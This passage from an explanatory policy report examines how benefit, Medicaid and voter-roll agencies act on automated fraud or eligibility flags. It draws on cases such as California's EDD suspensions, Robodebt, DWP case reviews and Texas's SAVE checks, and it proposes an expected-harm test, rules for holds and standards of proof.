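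Ordinary overpayments are also large. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £6.7 billion of Universal Credit in 2025–26, or 8.5 per cent of spending on the benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The department's *DWP blocks 1 billion in incorrect payments in drive to protect people* argues that overpayments can push claimants into debt, so early correction helps them too. This is a fair argument for checking early, but it supports stopping payment only if the claim is in fact wrong.

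Eligible people, meanwhile, go without benefits. An analyst for California's state legislature told NSPR (2022), a public radio station, that the state's unemployment agency flagged legitimate claims and delayed them by asking for information it already had. Strict identity checks and demands for documents can also deter some eligible people from applying. Sebastian Jilke's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility* (Route Fifty, 2026) describes a study, based on a survey of more than 2,200 people in the US, that identifies an "access-fraud trade-off".

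One inequality can hold both arguments. An office should hold a payment only if

p × L × (1 − r) > (1 − p) × H

Here p is the precision of the flag, L is the payment, r is the share of it the office could recover later, and H is the harm a hold does to an eligible person. The left side is the expected loss from paying, and the right side is the expected harm from holding.

Suppose that 40 per cent of flagged claims are wrong, the payment is £200 and the office could recover half of any money paid in error. Holding a flagged payment then prevents an average loss of £40 (0.4 × £200 × 0.5). The other 60 per cent of claims are valid, so the average harm from a hold is 0.6 × H, where H is the harm to a claimant with a valid claim. The hold is justified only if H is below about £67. If the office will eventually pay the £200, H is the cost of being without it in the meantime. A bank charge and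 a few days of borrowing might come to less than £67, but an eviction would cost far more.

The limit on H moves a great deal with precision and recovery. For a payment of £200:

| Precision | Nothing recoverable | Half recoverable | 90 per cent recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £67 | £33 | £7 |
| 40% | £133 | £67 | £13 |
| 80% | £800 | £400 | £80 |
| 95% | £3,800 | £1,900 | £380 |

Westmere's savings flag has a precision of 25 per cent at the lower threshold, and everyone it correctly flags has more than £16,000 in the bank. They could nearly always repay, so the right-hand column applies, and even a hold of a few days would be hard to justify. A flag for stolen identities belongs in the left-hand column.

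The formula treats a wrong claim as wrong in full, whereas a household overpaid by £30 out of £200 would lose £170 that it was entitled to. It omits the harm that a sudden stop does to people who made an honest mistake, and any fraud that a known policy of holding payments might deter. It also values a pound equally for the treasury and for someone with no savings. H grows unevenly with time, because a hold that does little harm on the 20th of the month may lose someone their tenancy on the 1st. Holding many claims at once raises H for every claimant, since they all need the same phone line. The formula also compares holding a payment only with paying it in full, although an office usually has other options.

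### California's 1.1 million stopped claims

California tried a narrow measure and a very broad one within a few months. *The 2022-23 Budget*, by the Legislative Analyst's Office, a nonpartisan adviser to the state legislature, describes the results. Even before the pandemic, the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) sent about 40 per cent of unemployment applications to staff for manual checks, often because of minor discrepancies. Staff could handle about 2,000 a day, but an average of 24,000 a day arrived from May to July 2020, and 1.7 million claims were waiting by September.

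A team appointed by the governor found that manual review uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 that staff flagged. If the review missed no fraud, the probability p that a flagged claim was fraudulent was 0.002. Delaying an unrecoverable $1,000 payment would then have been justified only if the delay did less than about $2 of harm to an eligible worker, and many eligible workers waited for months.

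Serious fraud occurred elsewhere, in a temporary federal programme for self-employed people. EDD had no payroll records to check these claims against. Applicants could backdate them to the start of the pandemic, so a thief's first payment might be several thousand dollars. When EDD stopped backdating claims automatically, fraudulent claims fell sharply, and genuine applicants could still receive current benefits. EDD then introduced ID.me, which compares a photo or video of the applicant with their identity document, and new claims in the federal programme kept falling.

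In December 2020 EDD hired Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, to score nearly 10 million claims filed before EDD began using ID.me. EDD stopped payment on the 1.1 million claims scored as suspicious, without warning anyone. Claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me or lose their accounts permanently. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) told legislators in September 2022 that at least 600,000 of the claims proved legitimate, and that these claimants missed weeks of payments before they could unfreeze their accounts. ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*, which gives a higher total than the analyst, reports that the rush to verify caused further delays and that many people had gone at least a month without benefits.

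At best, about 45 per cent of the flags were right. Even if EDD could not have recovered any fraudulent payments, stopping payments was justified only if the harm to an eligible worker was less than about 83 cents for each dollar withheld. The true limit was probably lower, because EDD treated people who never confirmed their identity as fraudulent. Many of them had already used up their benefits and had little reason to log in, and others gave up after failing to get their documents through. EDD suspected $1.3 billion of fraud in the state's regular unemployment programme, but the Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the figure could be as low as $100 million, out of $35 billion paid.

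It is also unclear what the scores measured. StateScoop's *Automated public-benefit fraud detection used by states subject of new FTC complaint* covers a complaint by EPIC about the software, which sorts people into five risk levels. One alert went off when someone checked the balance on a benefits card 12 or more times in a year. This example comes from food assistance and may not explain California's flags, but it shows how weak an indicator can be, because people with very little money have good reason to check their balance often.

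EDD could have done less harm by asking all 1.1 million people to verify their identity within two weeks, sending a reminder, and stopping payment only to those who did not reply. Some thieves would have collected two more weeks of benefit. Or it could have started with a random sample of 1,000 flagged claims, which would have shown that a high share were genuine before the other 1,099,000 people lost their income. EDD did take a milder approach to another bottleneck in July 2021, when it began paying people while they waited for eligibility interviews.

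### Goldberg and Mathews

Since 1970, US courts have considered how much an agency must establish before it stops a benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but offered an in-person hearing only after payments had ended. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. Recipients had a right to a hearing before payments stopped, where they could speak, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official had to base the decision on evidence from the hearing and give reasons.

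The court's main reason was that stopping welfare during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live." Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would rarely recover money from people who turned out to be ineligible. He also predicted that agencies would respond by investigating people exhaustively before paying them anything. The second objection is serious because protections against stopping payments can make an office slower to approve them in the first place.

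*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way. George Eldridge received Social Security disability benefits, and officials ended them after medical reports suggested that his condition had improved. He could reply in writing beforehand but would get a hearing only afterwards. By six votes to two, the court found this sufficient. It set out three factors that courts still weigh:

- the private interest at stake
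- the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Disability benefits did not depend on need, so the court expected the typical recipient to suffer less than someone on welfare. It also thought medical reports were easier to judge on paper than the credibility disputes common in welfare cases. A claimant who won later would receive full back payment.

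The first factor corresponds to H, the risk of mistake to 1 − p, and the government's interest partly to L × (1 − r). The test also covers the value of an additional safeguard, which the inequality leaves out. If one phone call would expose half of the false flags, an office has a weak case for holding the money without making the call, even when a hold is better than payment under the inequality.

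The factors were as hard to estimate then as they are now. The parties in *Mathews* offered reversal rates from 3.3 per cent to 58.6 per cent, depending on which decisions they counted. The dissent pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were sleeping in one bed. A back payment would not have undone that harm. Both cases also assume that an official can give reasons for ending a particular person's benefit, but in December 2020 EDD had little more than a score.

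### Medicaid and credible allegations of fraud

Medicaid is the joint federal and state health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Its rules go further than most in requiring early action. Under section 455.23 of title 42 of the federal regulations, a state must suspend all Medicaid payments to a health-care provider once it determines that there is a "credible allegation of fraud" and an investigation is pending, unless it has good cause not to.

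The allegation can come from a hotline or from data mining, so a flag is enough to start the process. But the state must find signs that the allegation is reliable and review the evidence case by case. It normally notifies the provider within five days of suspending payment, though law enforcement can ask it to delay the notice for up to 90 days. The state can keep paying if it has good cause, such as a risk that patients would lose access to care. It can also suspend payment for only one type of claim. The federal rule sets no fixed end date, so a suspension can last as long as the investigation and any court case.

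Minnesota shows why such a power exists. Its Housing Stabilization Services programme paid providers through Medicaid to help disabled and older people find and keep housing. Officials had expected it to cost about $2.6 million a year, but it paid out more than $100 million in 2024. During 2025 the state suspended payments to dozens of the programme's providers over credible allegations of fraud. It closed the programme that October, so clients of honest providers lost the service too. *Learn from Minnesota how to combat program fraud*, a memo from the centrist think tank Third Way, blames weaknesses across the state's social programmes, including verification after payment and oversight that did not grow with spending.

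In 2013, New Mexico suspended payments to 15 mental health and addiction providers after an outside audit. The state's attorney general eventually cleared all 15 of fraud, but several had closed by then. A provider is more likely than a household to have reserves, but it also has staff to pay, and suspending its payments also harms patients, who are not under suspicion.

### Being reviewed is a burden too

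In Britain's Targeted Case Reviews, most people's Universal Credit payments continue unchanged while staff check whether they are correct. Over three years, the Department for Work and Pensions completed 1,149,940 reviews and found 243,600 incorrect claims, including some underpayments (*Targeted Case Review Management Information*, 2025). Staff therefore found nothing to correct in about 906,000 reviews.

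The share of incorrect claims fell from 32 per cent in the first year to 24 and then 20 per cent. The National Audit Office notes that the last figure was below what DWP had expected, although Universal Credit overpayments were also falling at the time. Stevens points out that the first year's rate was similar to what DWP found in random samples, which suggests that the targeting added little at that stage.

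The programme can still be good value. DWP estimates that it saves £1.168 billion, about half of which is future overpayments it expects to have prevented. After subtracting the £443 million that Stevens lists in annual budgets, the net saving is roughly £800 for each correct claim reviewed, so the average review would have to do that much harm to a correctly paid claimant before the programme did more harm than good. Most reviews probably do much less. But the savings estimate depends on DWP's assumptions about how long each error would have lasted, and part of the money comes from poor households that made honest mistakes.

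An average also doesn't show which people a review affects worst. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol, whom it calls Jane. DWP had known about her history of suicidal thoughts since 2018. A review that began in August 2024 lasted 11 months and led to a demand for nearly £2,000. An independent examiner later found that DWP had wrongly advised her about service charges, one of the issues in that review. DWP is supposed to leave six months between reviews, but it opened the next one within three months. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026 and finished it in May, then began another on 12 November. It also ignored several of her requests to speak to its welfare team. DWP has apologised and told her that she will face no more reviews.

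One case cannot show how common this is, but the interviews by Bennett and colleagues at York also raised significant questions about the fairness of the process. In September 2026 the York team published a project report, *Millions Reviewed*, on making reviews fairer for claimants. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* page offers the report with a video and guides to the process. Such work will be needed more as the reviews expand. The government has extended them to 2031 and added similar checks on Pension Credit, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025).

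How DWP chooses people for review therefore matters even when the final decision is right. DWP made its October 2026 statement on AI referrals in response to an MP's question. The MP had also asked what share of referred claims DWP upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as age and disability. The answer on the UK Parliament website contains no outcome rates or figures for any group.

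Staff still make all the decisions in the live test of a selection model that IBTimes UK reported the following month. This protects people against a wrong finding by software, but those selected still receive a letter, have to search for documents and worry.

With a better model that had a success rate of 30 per cent instead of 20, DWP could have found the 187,800 incorrect claims of 2024–25 with about 626,000 reviews, and nearly 300,000 fewer people with correct claims would have been reviewed. The benefit disappears if the model keeps selecting the same groups or the same person. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that a system for detecting fraud in Universal Credit advances discriminated against older people, disabled people and some nationalities. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at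 Risk* says that DWP's own analyses of its advances model and several pilot tools found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. Before using the new model widely, DWP should therefore publish its selection rates and results by group and the number of people it selects more than once.

### Rules for a hold

An office should contact the person before it withholds any money, and give them a realistic time to reply. The main exception is suspected identity theft, where a message to the address on the claim may reach the thief. In that case, the office can use contact details from an older record. Before contacting the person, the office should search its own files so that it does not ask for anything it already has.

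If an agency still needs to protect money, it should withhold the smallest amount that would do so, as California did when it stopped automatic backdating. When the whole entitlement is in doubt, as it was for Pike, no part of the payment is clearly undisputed. Westmere could still pay Pike enough for rent and food, and recover the money later if she turned out to be ineligible.

A named official should authorise each hold and record the evidence, the amount at risk, the likely harm and why the office cannot wait. For a batch of similar cases, the official should test a random sample and see the results before authorising the rest. An official who had to sign for 1.1 million suspensions would have had a strong reason to ask how many were likely to be wrong.

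Every hold needs an end date. Westmere might allow ten working days, after which payment restarts automatically unless an official records new evidence that justifies an extension. An unanswered letter or an office backlog should not count as new evidence. Automatic enforcement would also help with repeated reviews. If DWP built its six-month gap into the software that selects claims, nobody would have to complain to enforce it.

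Some people cannot safely go without money even for ten days. The letter announcing a hold should give them a direct way to reach someone who can release an emergency payment the same day. That person should ask about rent, food, medicine and children, and should not require the claimant to disprove the flag before releasing the payment.

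## Establishing the facts after a flag

A time limit on holding someone's payment helps only if the office uses the time to find out whether the claim is right. The procedure is much the same whether the flag came from a bank list, a statistical model or a tip-off:

1. Check the records the office already holds or can lawfully get from other agencies.
2. Confirm that the flag concerns this person, using more than a name and date of birth.
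3. Look for evidence that is independent of the flag and concerns the fact in dispute.
4. Tell the person what the office found, where it came from and what could happen next.
5. Hear the reply and check it.
6. Apply the legal test, one condition at a time.
7. Record the finding and the reasons.

Searching files and confirming identity come first because they require nothing from the claimant and can settle the matter without a letter. The later steps often overlap. Westmere's reviewer could not look for evidence about Nora Pike's brother until she mentioned him, so the reviewer had to go back and check the appointment afterwards.

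The letter to the claimant has to be specific. If Westmere had mentioned only "a discrepancy in your savings", Pike might have sent statements for the wrong account. Checking each condition of the legal test separately also helps, because it keeps a strong answer to one question, such as how much is in Pike's account, from being taken as an answer to another, such as whose money it is.

### Burden of proof and silence

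The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the facts stay unclear. Someone making a new claim usually has to show that they qualify. Once a benefit is being paid, an office that wants to end it or reclaim money normally has to show that the award was wrong.

In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a Northern Irish case about a funeral payment, the House of Lords described benefit decisions as a joint investigation. Claimants must still supply the information they can. But the department knows which questions to ask, and it must trace information that is available only to it.

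A badly written letter can unintentionally reverse the burden of proof. If Westmere tells Pike to prove within 14 days that her savings are below the limit or lose her benefit, she has to disprove the flag without the office having to prove it.

Such a letter also treats silence as evidence, as Michigan's MiDAS did. Suppose Westmere writes to 1,000 flagged claimants, of whom 250 have wrong claims. People with wrong claims may be more reluctant to answer, so assume that 40 per cent of them stay silent, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The silent group then contains 100 wrong claims and 150 right ones. In terms of odds:

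odds after silence = odds before × (share of wrong claims that stay silent ÷ share of right claims that stay silent)

A failure to reply doubles the odds that the claim is wrong from 1/3 to 2/3, which is a 40 per cent chance. But 60 per cent of the people who would lose their benefit for not replying are entitled to it. Some of them will have moved, been in hospital or left the envelope unopened because official letters frighten them.

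If a claimant doesn't reply, the office can phone, write to another address or ask a third party for the evidence. If several attempts fail and the law requires claimants to answer, the office may be able to stop the benefit for that reason. The record should then give failure to reply as the reason and make no finding about savings. Otherwise a claimant who never opened the letter is recorded as having been overpaid, and the case may count as a confirmed overpayment in the training data for the next model.

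### Detroit's face recognition settlement

Evidence is independent of a flag if it could have been different had the flag been wrong. A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how easily investigators can miss that their evidence depends on the flag.

In 2018 a thief stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Detroit shop. Police requested a face recognition search of a still from the security video, which returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. Detectives put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

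The line-up repeated the evidence from the software search rather than adding to it. The software had searched a large collection of photos for someone who resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then chose the person in the line-up who looked most like that man. If the software had selected an innocent man for his resemblance, the contractor would be likely to choose him too. A phone record placing Williams elsewhere, or a sale of the stolen watches, could have shown whether he was the thief.

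Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Before putting a suspect found by the software in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

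Independent evidence can come from the same organisation as the flag. Pike's bank statements came from the bank that had reported her balance, but unlike the balance, they showed who had paid the money in.

### The US law on data matching

Section 552a(p) of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires much of this procedure for some programmes. Congress added it through the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. It mainly covers computer comparisons that agencies use to check eligibility for federal benefits or to recover benefit payments.

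An agency may not suspend, end or reduce a payment, issue a final denial, or take other adverse action because of a match until it has verified the information, notified the person and given them time to reply. The table applies the clauses to Pike as if her benefit were federal.

| Clause | Requirement | Pike's case |
|---|---|---|
| (p)(1)(A)(i) and (p)(2) | Investigate and confirm the specific information, including the amount, whether the person had access to it for their own use, and when | The amount is right, but £16,400 was not for her own use |
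| (p)(1)(A)(ii) | Alternatively, a Data Integrity Board of senior officials finds that the data show only who received a benefit from the source agency and how much, and that they are very likely to be accurate | Unavailable, because a bank balance is not a benefit payment |
| (p)(1)(B) | Send a notice that states the findings and explains how to contest them | A letter naming the £19,400 |
| (p)(1)(C) | Wait until the programme's response period ends, or 30 days if it has none | Payments continue |
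| (p)(3) | Exception: act sooner if waiting could harm or seriously threaten public health or safety | A dispute over savings would not qualify |

The most useful words for Pike are "for such individual's own use", because they direct the agency to check whether the money was for her own use, which her bank's list could not show. The agency must also meet all the conditions, so it still has to verify the information if a claimant ignores the notice. Because the prohibition covers suspensions, the agency cannot suspend payments while it checks.

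The law also requires an agency that supplies data to stop if it has reason to believe that the recipient is not verifying matches or giving notice.

Its scope is much narrower than its principle. It protects only US citizens and permanent residents. It excludes most matches that an agency makes using only its own records. It also excludes matches for tax administration, so it does not cover the IRS's refund filters, and since 2010 it has excluded matches by the federal health department to find fraud, waste and abuse. A statistical score based on a single agency's files could therefore do as much harm as a data match without triggering any of these duties.

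### Medicaid data and European border checks

Medicaid has a similar rule for patients (42 CFR 435.952). A state compares the income an applicant reports with electronic records, such as wage data. If both figures are at or below the limit, the state must treat them as compatible, even if they differ. For example, if the limit is $1,800 a month, someone who reports $1,200 and whose records show $1,500 qualifies without sending a payslip.

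If the records show $2,100, the state must ask the person for an explanation or further information. It may not deny, end or reduce coverage based on the electronic data unless it has done this and given the person notice and the right to a hearing.

The rule gives much more protection to people who answer than to people who do not. After the pandemic, states rechecked the eligibility of nearly everyone on Medicaid, and more than 25 million people lost coverage. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that about 69 per cent of them lost it for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form. Many in this group may have been ineligible, but the states had not established that.

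Under the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to national units, which compare the data with databases and preset criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. A person must review each match. In case C-817/19, decided in June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice noted that individual review showed at least five in six of the people identified automatically in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly matched.

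The court upheld the directive but read it strictly. Reviewers need clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match gives reasonable grounds to suspect the passenger, and they must document the review. If they find no such grounds, they may not pass the match on to the police. If the software's result differs from that of the individual review, the authorities must give preference to the review. The court also ruled out machine learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention.

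The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) applies the same idea to visitors who do not need a visa. Software checks each application against security and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. It automatically approves applications with no match. A central unit checks whether each match really concerns the applicant and discards false matches. A national unit handles the rest and can ask for documents or an interview. It must assess each person individually and may never refuse an application automatically because of a risk indicator. The EU scheduled ETIAS to start in the last quarter of 2026, with a transitional period of at least six months in which travellers can still enter without an authorisation.

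### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme put the burden of establishing the facts on claimants on a scale few other programmes have matched. It began with a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. The Department of Human Services compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income benefit recipients had declared each fortnight. If the yearly figure was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference online.

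Many people could not show what they had earned each fortnight, because they needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. The department then divided their yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. Previously, staff had often asked employers for payroll records, but the new scheme left recipients to get them.

Averaging gives the right answer only for someone with steady earnings. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software would calculate:

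(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$5,850

She owes nothing. Every number used in the calculation was correct, but the yearly total does not show when she earned the money. In many cases the department also added a 10 per cent recovery fee.

The scheme was unlawful because it averaged people's earnings, while the benefit depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging would probably not comply with the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, held in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these decisions, so no higher court ruled on the point. It kept sending demands to everyone else.

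In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken to repay a debt calculated by averaging her income. The court declared that the information before the decision-maker could not support a conclusion that she owed the money.

A class action established that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel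 mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle claims arising from the inquiry's evidence.

Some recipients had under-reported their income, and the mismatch was a reasonable basis for asking them about it. The department could have found those people by obtaining payroll records, but the cost per case would have cancelled out much of the saving it had promised.

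### SAVE and the Texas voter roll

Texas made a similar mistake with a different kind of record. SAVE, the US citizenship-checking tool, was created in the 1980s to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) linked it to Social Security records and let states upload entire voter rolls. According to an investigation by The Texas Tribune (2026) and ProPublica, SAVE first looks up a voter's citizenship in the Social Security data. If the data does not show that the voter is a citizen, DHS searches other databases, where it can be difficult to find all the information on one person. Many immigrants receive a Social Security number long before they become citizens, so their Social Security records may be years out of date.

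Texas ran its 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. Its agreement with the federal government required "additional verification" before the state contacted anyone, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*. The state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, keeps copies of the citizenship documents people show it. But the Texas secretary of state's office sent the names to 177 counties without checking them against those copies, and later explained it was not an investigative agency.

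The office should have known better, because in 2019 it had announced a list of 95,000 potential noncitizens, many of whom turned out to be naturalised citizens with outdated records. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the state settled a lawsuit over the list by agreeing to new procedures.

Most of the counties that reported to their professional association in 2025 relied on mailing letters. Voters had 30 days to prove their citizenship before the county cancelled their registration. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa, became a citizen as a teenager when his parents did. He had a US passport but wanted to show it in person instead of sending a copy, and Denton County cancelled his registration before he did. The federal government warns in its fact sheet that SAVE may fail to confirm the citizenship of people in his position.

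When NPR reported on Denton's 84 flagged voters, 14 had proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had said on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and county staff had registered them by mistake. The other 56, including Nel, had lost their registrations for not proving citizenship in time, and five of the letters sent to them had come back undelivered. Nel could get back on the roll by showing his passport, even at a polling place. But in a survey that NPR cites, 7 per cent of adult citizens in Texas had no easy access to documents proving their citizenship.

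Results varied widely by county. The figures below come from The Texas Tribune, except Maricopa's, which come from Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026).

| County | Flagged voters | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Duval, Texas | 3 | 3 |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 |
| Potter, Texas | 9 | at least 3 |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | at least 12 |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | at least 11 |
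| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 |
| Maricopa, Arizona | 60 | 52 |

The Maricopa figures cover only the flagged people who had voting records, and another 77 had none. In Travis, 65 flagged people had already proved their citizenship, according to a county filing cited by The Washington Times (2026), compared with the 11 that DPS had confirmed by December 2025. In Missouri, state officials had told counties to block flagged voters from voting while they checked the results. They restored the wrongly flagged voters in January 2026.

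Texas finally asked DPS to check the list on 4 May 2026 and had the results by 16 June. In the summer it told counties to reinstate voters who had shown DPS proof of citizenship. The Texas Tribune reported at the time that nobody knew how many registrations the counties had cancelled, or how many of those belonged to citizens.

The state published its results on 15 September. According to the press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026), 578 of the 2,724 people (21 per cent) had demonstrated citizenship. For 506 of them, the proof came from passport data added to SAVE after the first search. Checking licence records first would have spared some voters a letter, but perhaps not most of them. Waiting for the passport data and running the search again would have helped more.

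In the 97 counties that had checked records or sent letters, the Texas Tribune's earlier survey found that just over 5 per cent of flagged voters were citizens. Much of the rise to 21 per cent probably came from officials checking more records, so even the later figure is a minimum. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (2026) describes an examination of SAVE that found a similar share, 22 per cent.

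Texas referred 117 people for investigation over possible noncitizen voting. State and federal officials also announced charges against seven people (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*). Another 2,029 flagged people had neither demonstrated citizenship nor been referred. Some were certainly noncitizens whom officials had registered by mistake and who never voted. Others may be citizens who did not answer a letter. Declare replaced 2,724 with 117 in its tracker of noncitizen cases. The new figure is a fair count of suspected voting but too low as a count of noncitizens on the roll.

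### The defence of SAVE and the court rulings

Officials defend SAVE as a source of leads. Brian Broderick, who runs the federal division responsible for it, told The Texas Tribune and ProPublica that when SAVE cannot verify someone's citizenship, the state has to decide what to do. Christina Adkins, the Texas elections director, said that most of the SAVE data agreed with the licence records. The Texas Tribune reported that Jane Nelson, then secretary of state, wrote to federal officials in April 2026 to question SAVE's accuracy, but also called it "a critically important data set". She noted in the letter that licence records can be wrong about citizenship too.

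These are reasonable points, and SAVE did find people who should not have been registered. Licence records are also more useful for clearing people than for accusing them, because proof that someone has become a citizen rarely goes out of date, while a record that someone is not a citizen can be wrong the day after they naturalise. Texas could have used the licence records to remove names from its list without treating those records as proof against anyone who remained.

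The 98 per cent accuracy rate that supporters also cite describes manual checks by federal staff, according to The Washington Times, so it does not measure how many automated flags are correct. By September 2026 SAVE had processed more than 65 million voters and flagged 28,635, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). If 22 per cent of those flags were wrong, about 6,300 citizens would have been affected.

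The US matching law requires verification before any cancellation, but it covers only federal benefits and federal employment, and a search of voter rolls does not appear to fit either category. However, in June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the expanded SAVE for violating the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. In July another judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio under an earlier settlement.

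The Supreme Court let the government resume using the expanded system in late September while the case continued. The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. Federal law bans systematic removals from voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election but permits individual inquiries. The majority objected that the lower court's order had blocked those inquiries too. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had not considered the possible harms, including that states might cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens. The order did not settle whether a SAVE flag is good enough evidence to remove anyone.

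### Matching the proof to the consequence

Benefits offices in Britain decide most facts on the *balance of probabilities*, meaning they accept a claim if it is more likely than not to be true. Westmere's flag has a precision of 51 per cent at the higher threshold, so a flag alone might seem to meet this standard.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the problem with this reasoning in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Suppose that 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. A spectator chosen at random is more likely than not (50.1 per cent) to have sneaked in. If that were enough proof, the organisers could sue all 1,000 and win every case, including against the 499 who had paid. Westmere would do much the same if it ended the benefit of everyone above its higher threshold. It would wrongly find against 980 claimants, whom its evidence could not distinguish from the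 other 1,000.

A reviewer can question a witness or check a document, and either could reveal that this particular claimant is an exception, whereas a precision rate can't show this. This difference remains even though, as some philosophers rightly reply, all evidence is statistical in the end, since witnesses and documents are also wrong some of the time.

More serious findings should also require more proof. To correct future payments, Westmere needs to show that the person's savings are probably over the limit now. To recover an overpayment, it must also establish when they passed the limit and how much it overpaid in each period. A finding of fraud requires evidence of what the person knew and intended. In US food assistance, officials at a disqualification hearing must find "clear and convincing evidence" of an intentional violation, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities.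 A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

In Britain, DWP can offer a person suspected of fraud a financial penalty as an alternative to prosecution. If the person accepts, no judge examines the evidence. Some people will accept because they are guilty and others because they fear a criminal court, so acceptance does not prove fraud. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that DWP was rescinding almost 200 non-criminal fines issued between 2023 and 2025 because of procedural errors and "insufficient evidence". Before offering a penalty, an agency should have a second officer confirm that the evidence, including evidence of intent, would support a prosecution.

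### A determination record for Nora Pike

Westmere's record of its finding should let a stranger follow the case from the flag to the result. Pike's might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flag | The banks' March list shows £19,400 in an account in Pike's name. Her claim form declares savings of £3,000. |
| Question to decide | Do savings that belong to Pike exceed £16,000? |
| Burden and standard | The benefit is in payment, so the office must show that she is over the limit, on the balance of probabilities. |
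| Records already held | Searched on 14 April. Nothing about money held for another person. |
| Identity | Name, date of birth and account number agree with the claim. Pike confirms that the account is hers. |
| Notice | Letter of 16 April giving the balance, its source and the savings rule, and asking whose money it is. Payments continue. |
| Reply | Received on 2 May. Pike says that £16,400 belongs to her brother, whose affairs she manages. |
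| Evidence independent of the flag | Two years of statements showing her brother's pension entering the account. A letter appointing Pike to manage his affairs, which the issuing body confirmed on 8 May. |
| Evidence against her account | None found. The balance does not contradict it. |
| Legal test | Money held for somebody else does not count as savings. £19,400 − £16,400 = £3,000, which is below the limit. |
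| Finding | Pike's entitlement stands. She has not been overpaid, and her declaration was correct. |
| Not decided | Whether her brother is entitled to any benefit. |
| Decision-maker | Named officer, 12 May, with authority to decide entitlement. |
| Notice of the result | Sent to Pike on 12 May with reasons and details of how to challenge the decision. |

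## Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent of the score

Nora Pike's reviewer treated the letter about her brother as evidence and checked it. A reviewer who had first seen "fraud risk: 87" on the screen could have followed the same steps, taken the letter for a convenient excuse and found against her, and the written record might have looked just as thorough.

### How a flag can bend a review

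*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite available evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to uphold a false flag, or to overlook a problem because no flag appeared. A reviewer who rejects every flag on principle also fails to exercise judgement. People who have seen software make mistakes tend to ignore it even when it is right, which is known as *algorithm aversion*.

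A score can also become an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Suppose a reviewer would put the chance that Pike was over the limit at 30 per cent after reading only her file. If the same reviewer also saw the 87, they might settle on 60 per cent without learning anything new about whose money it was.

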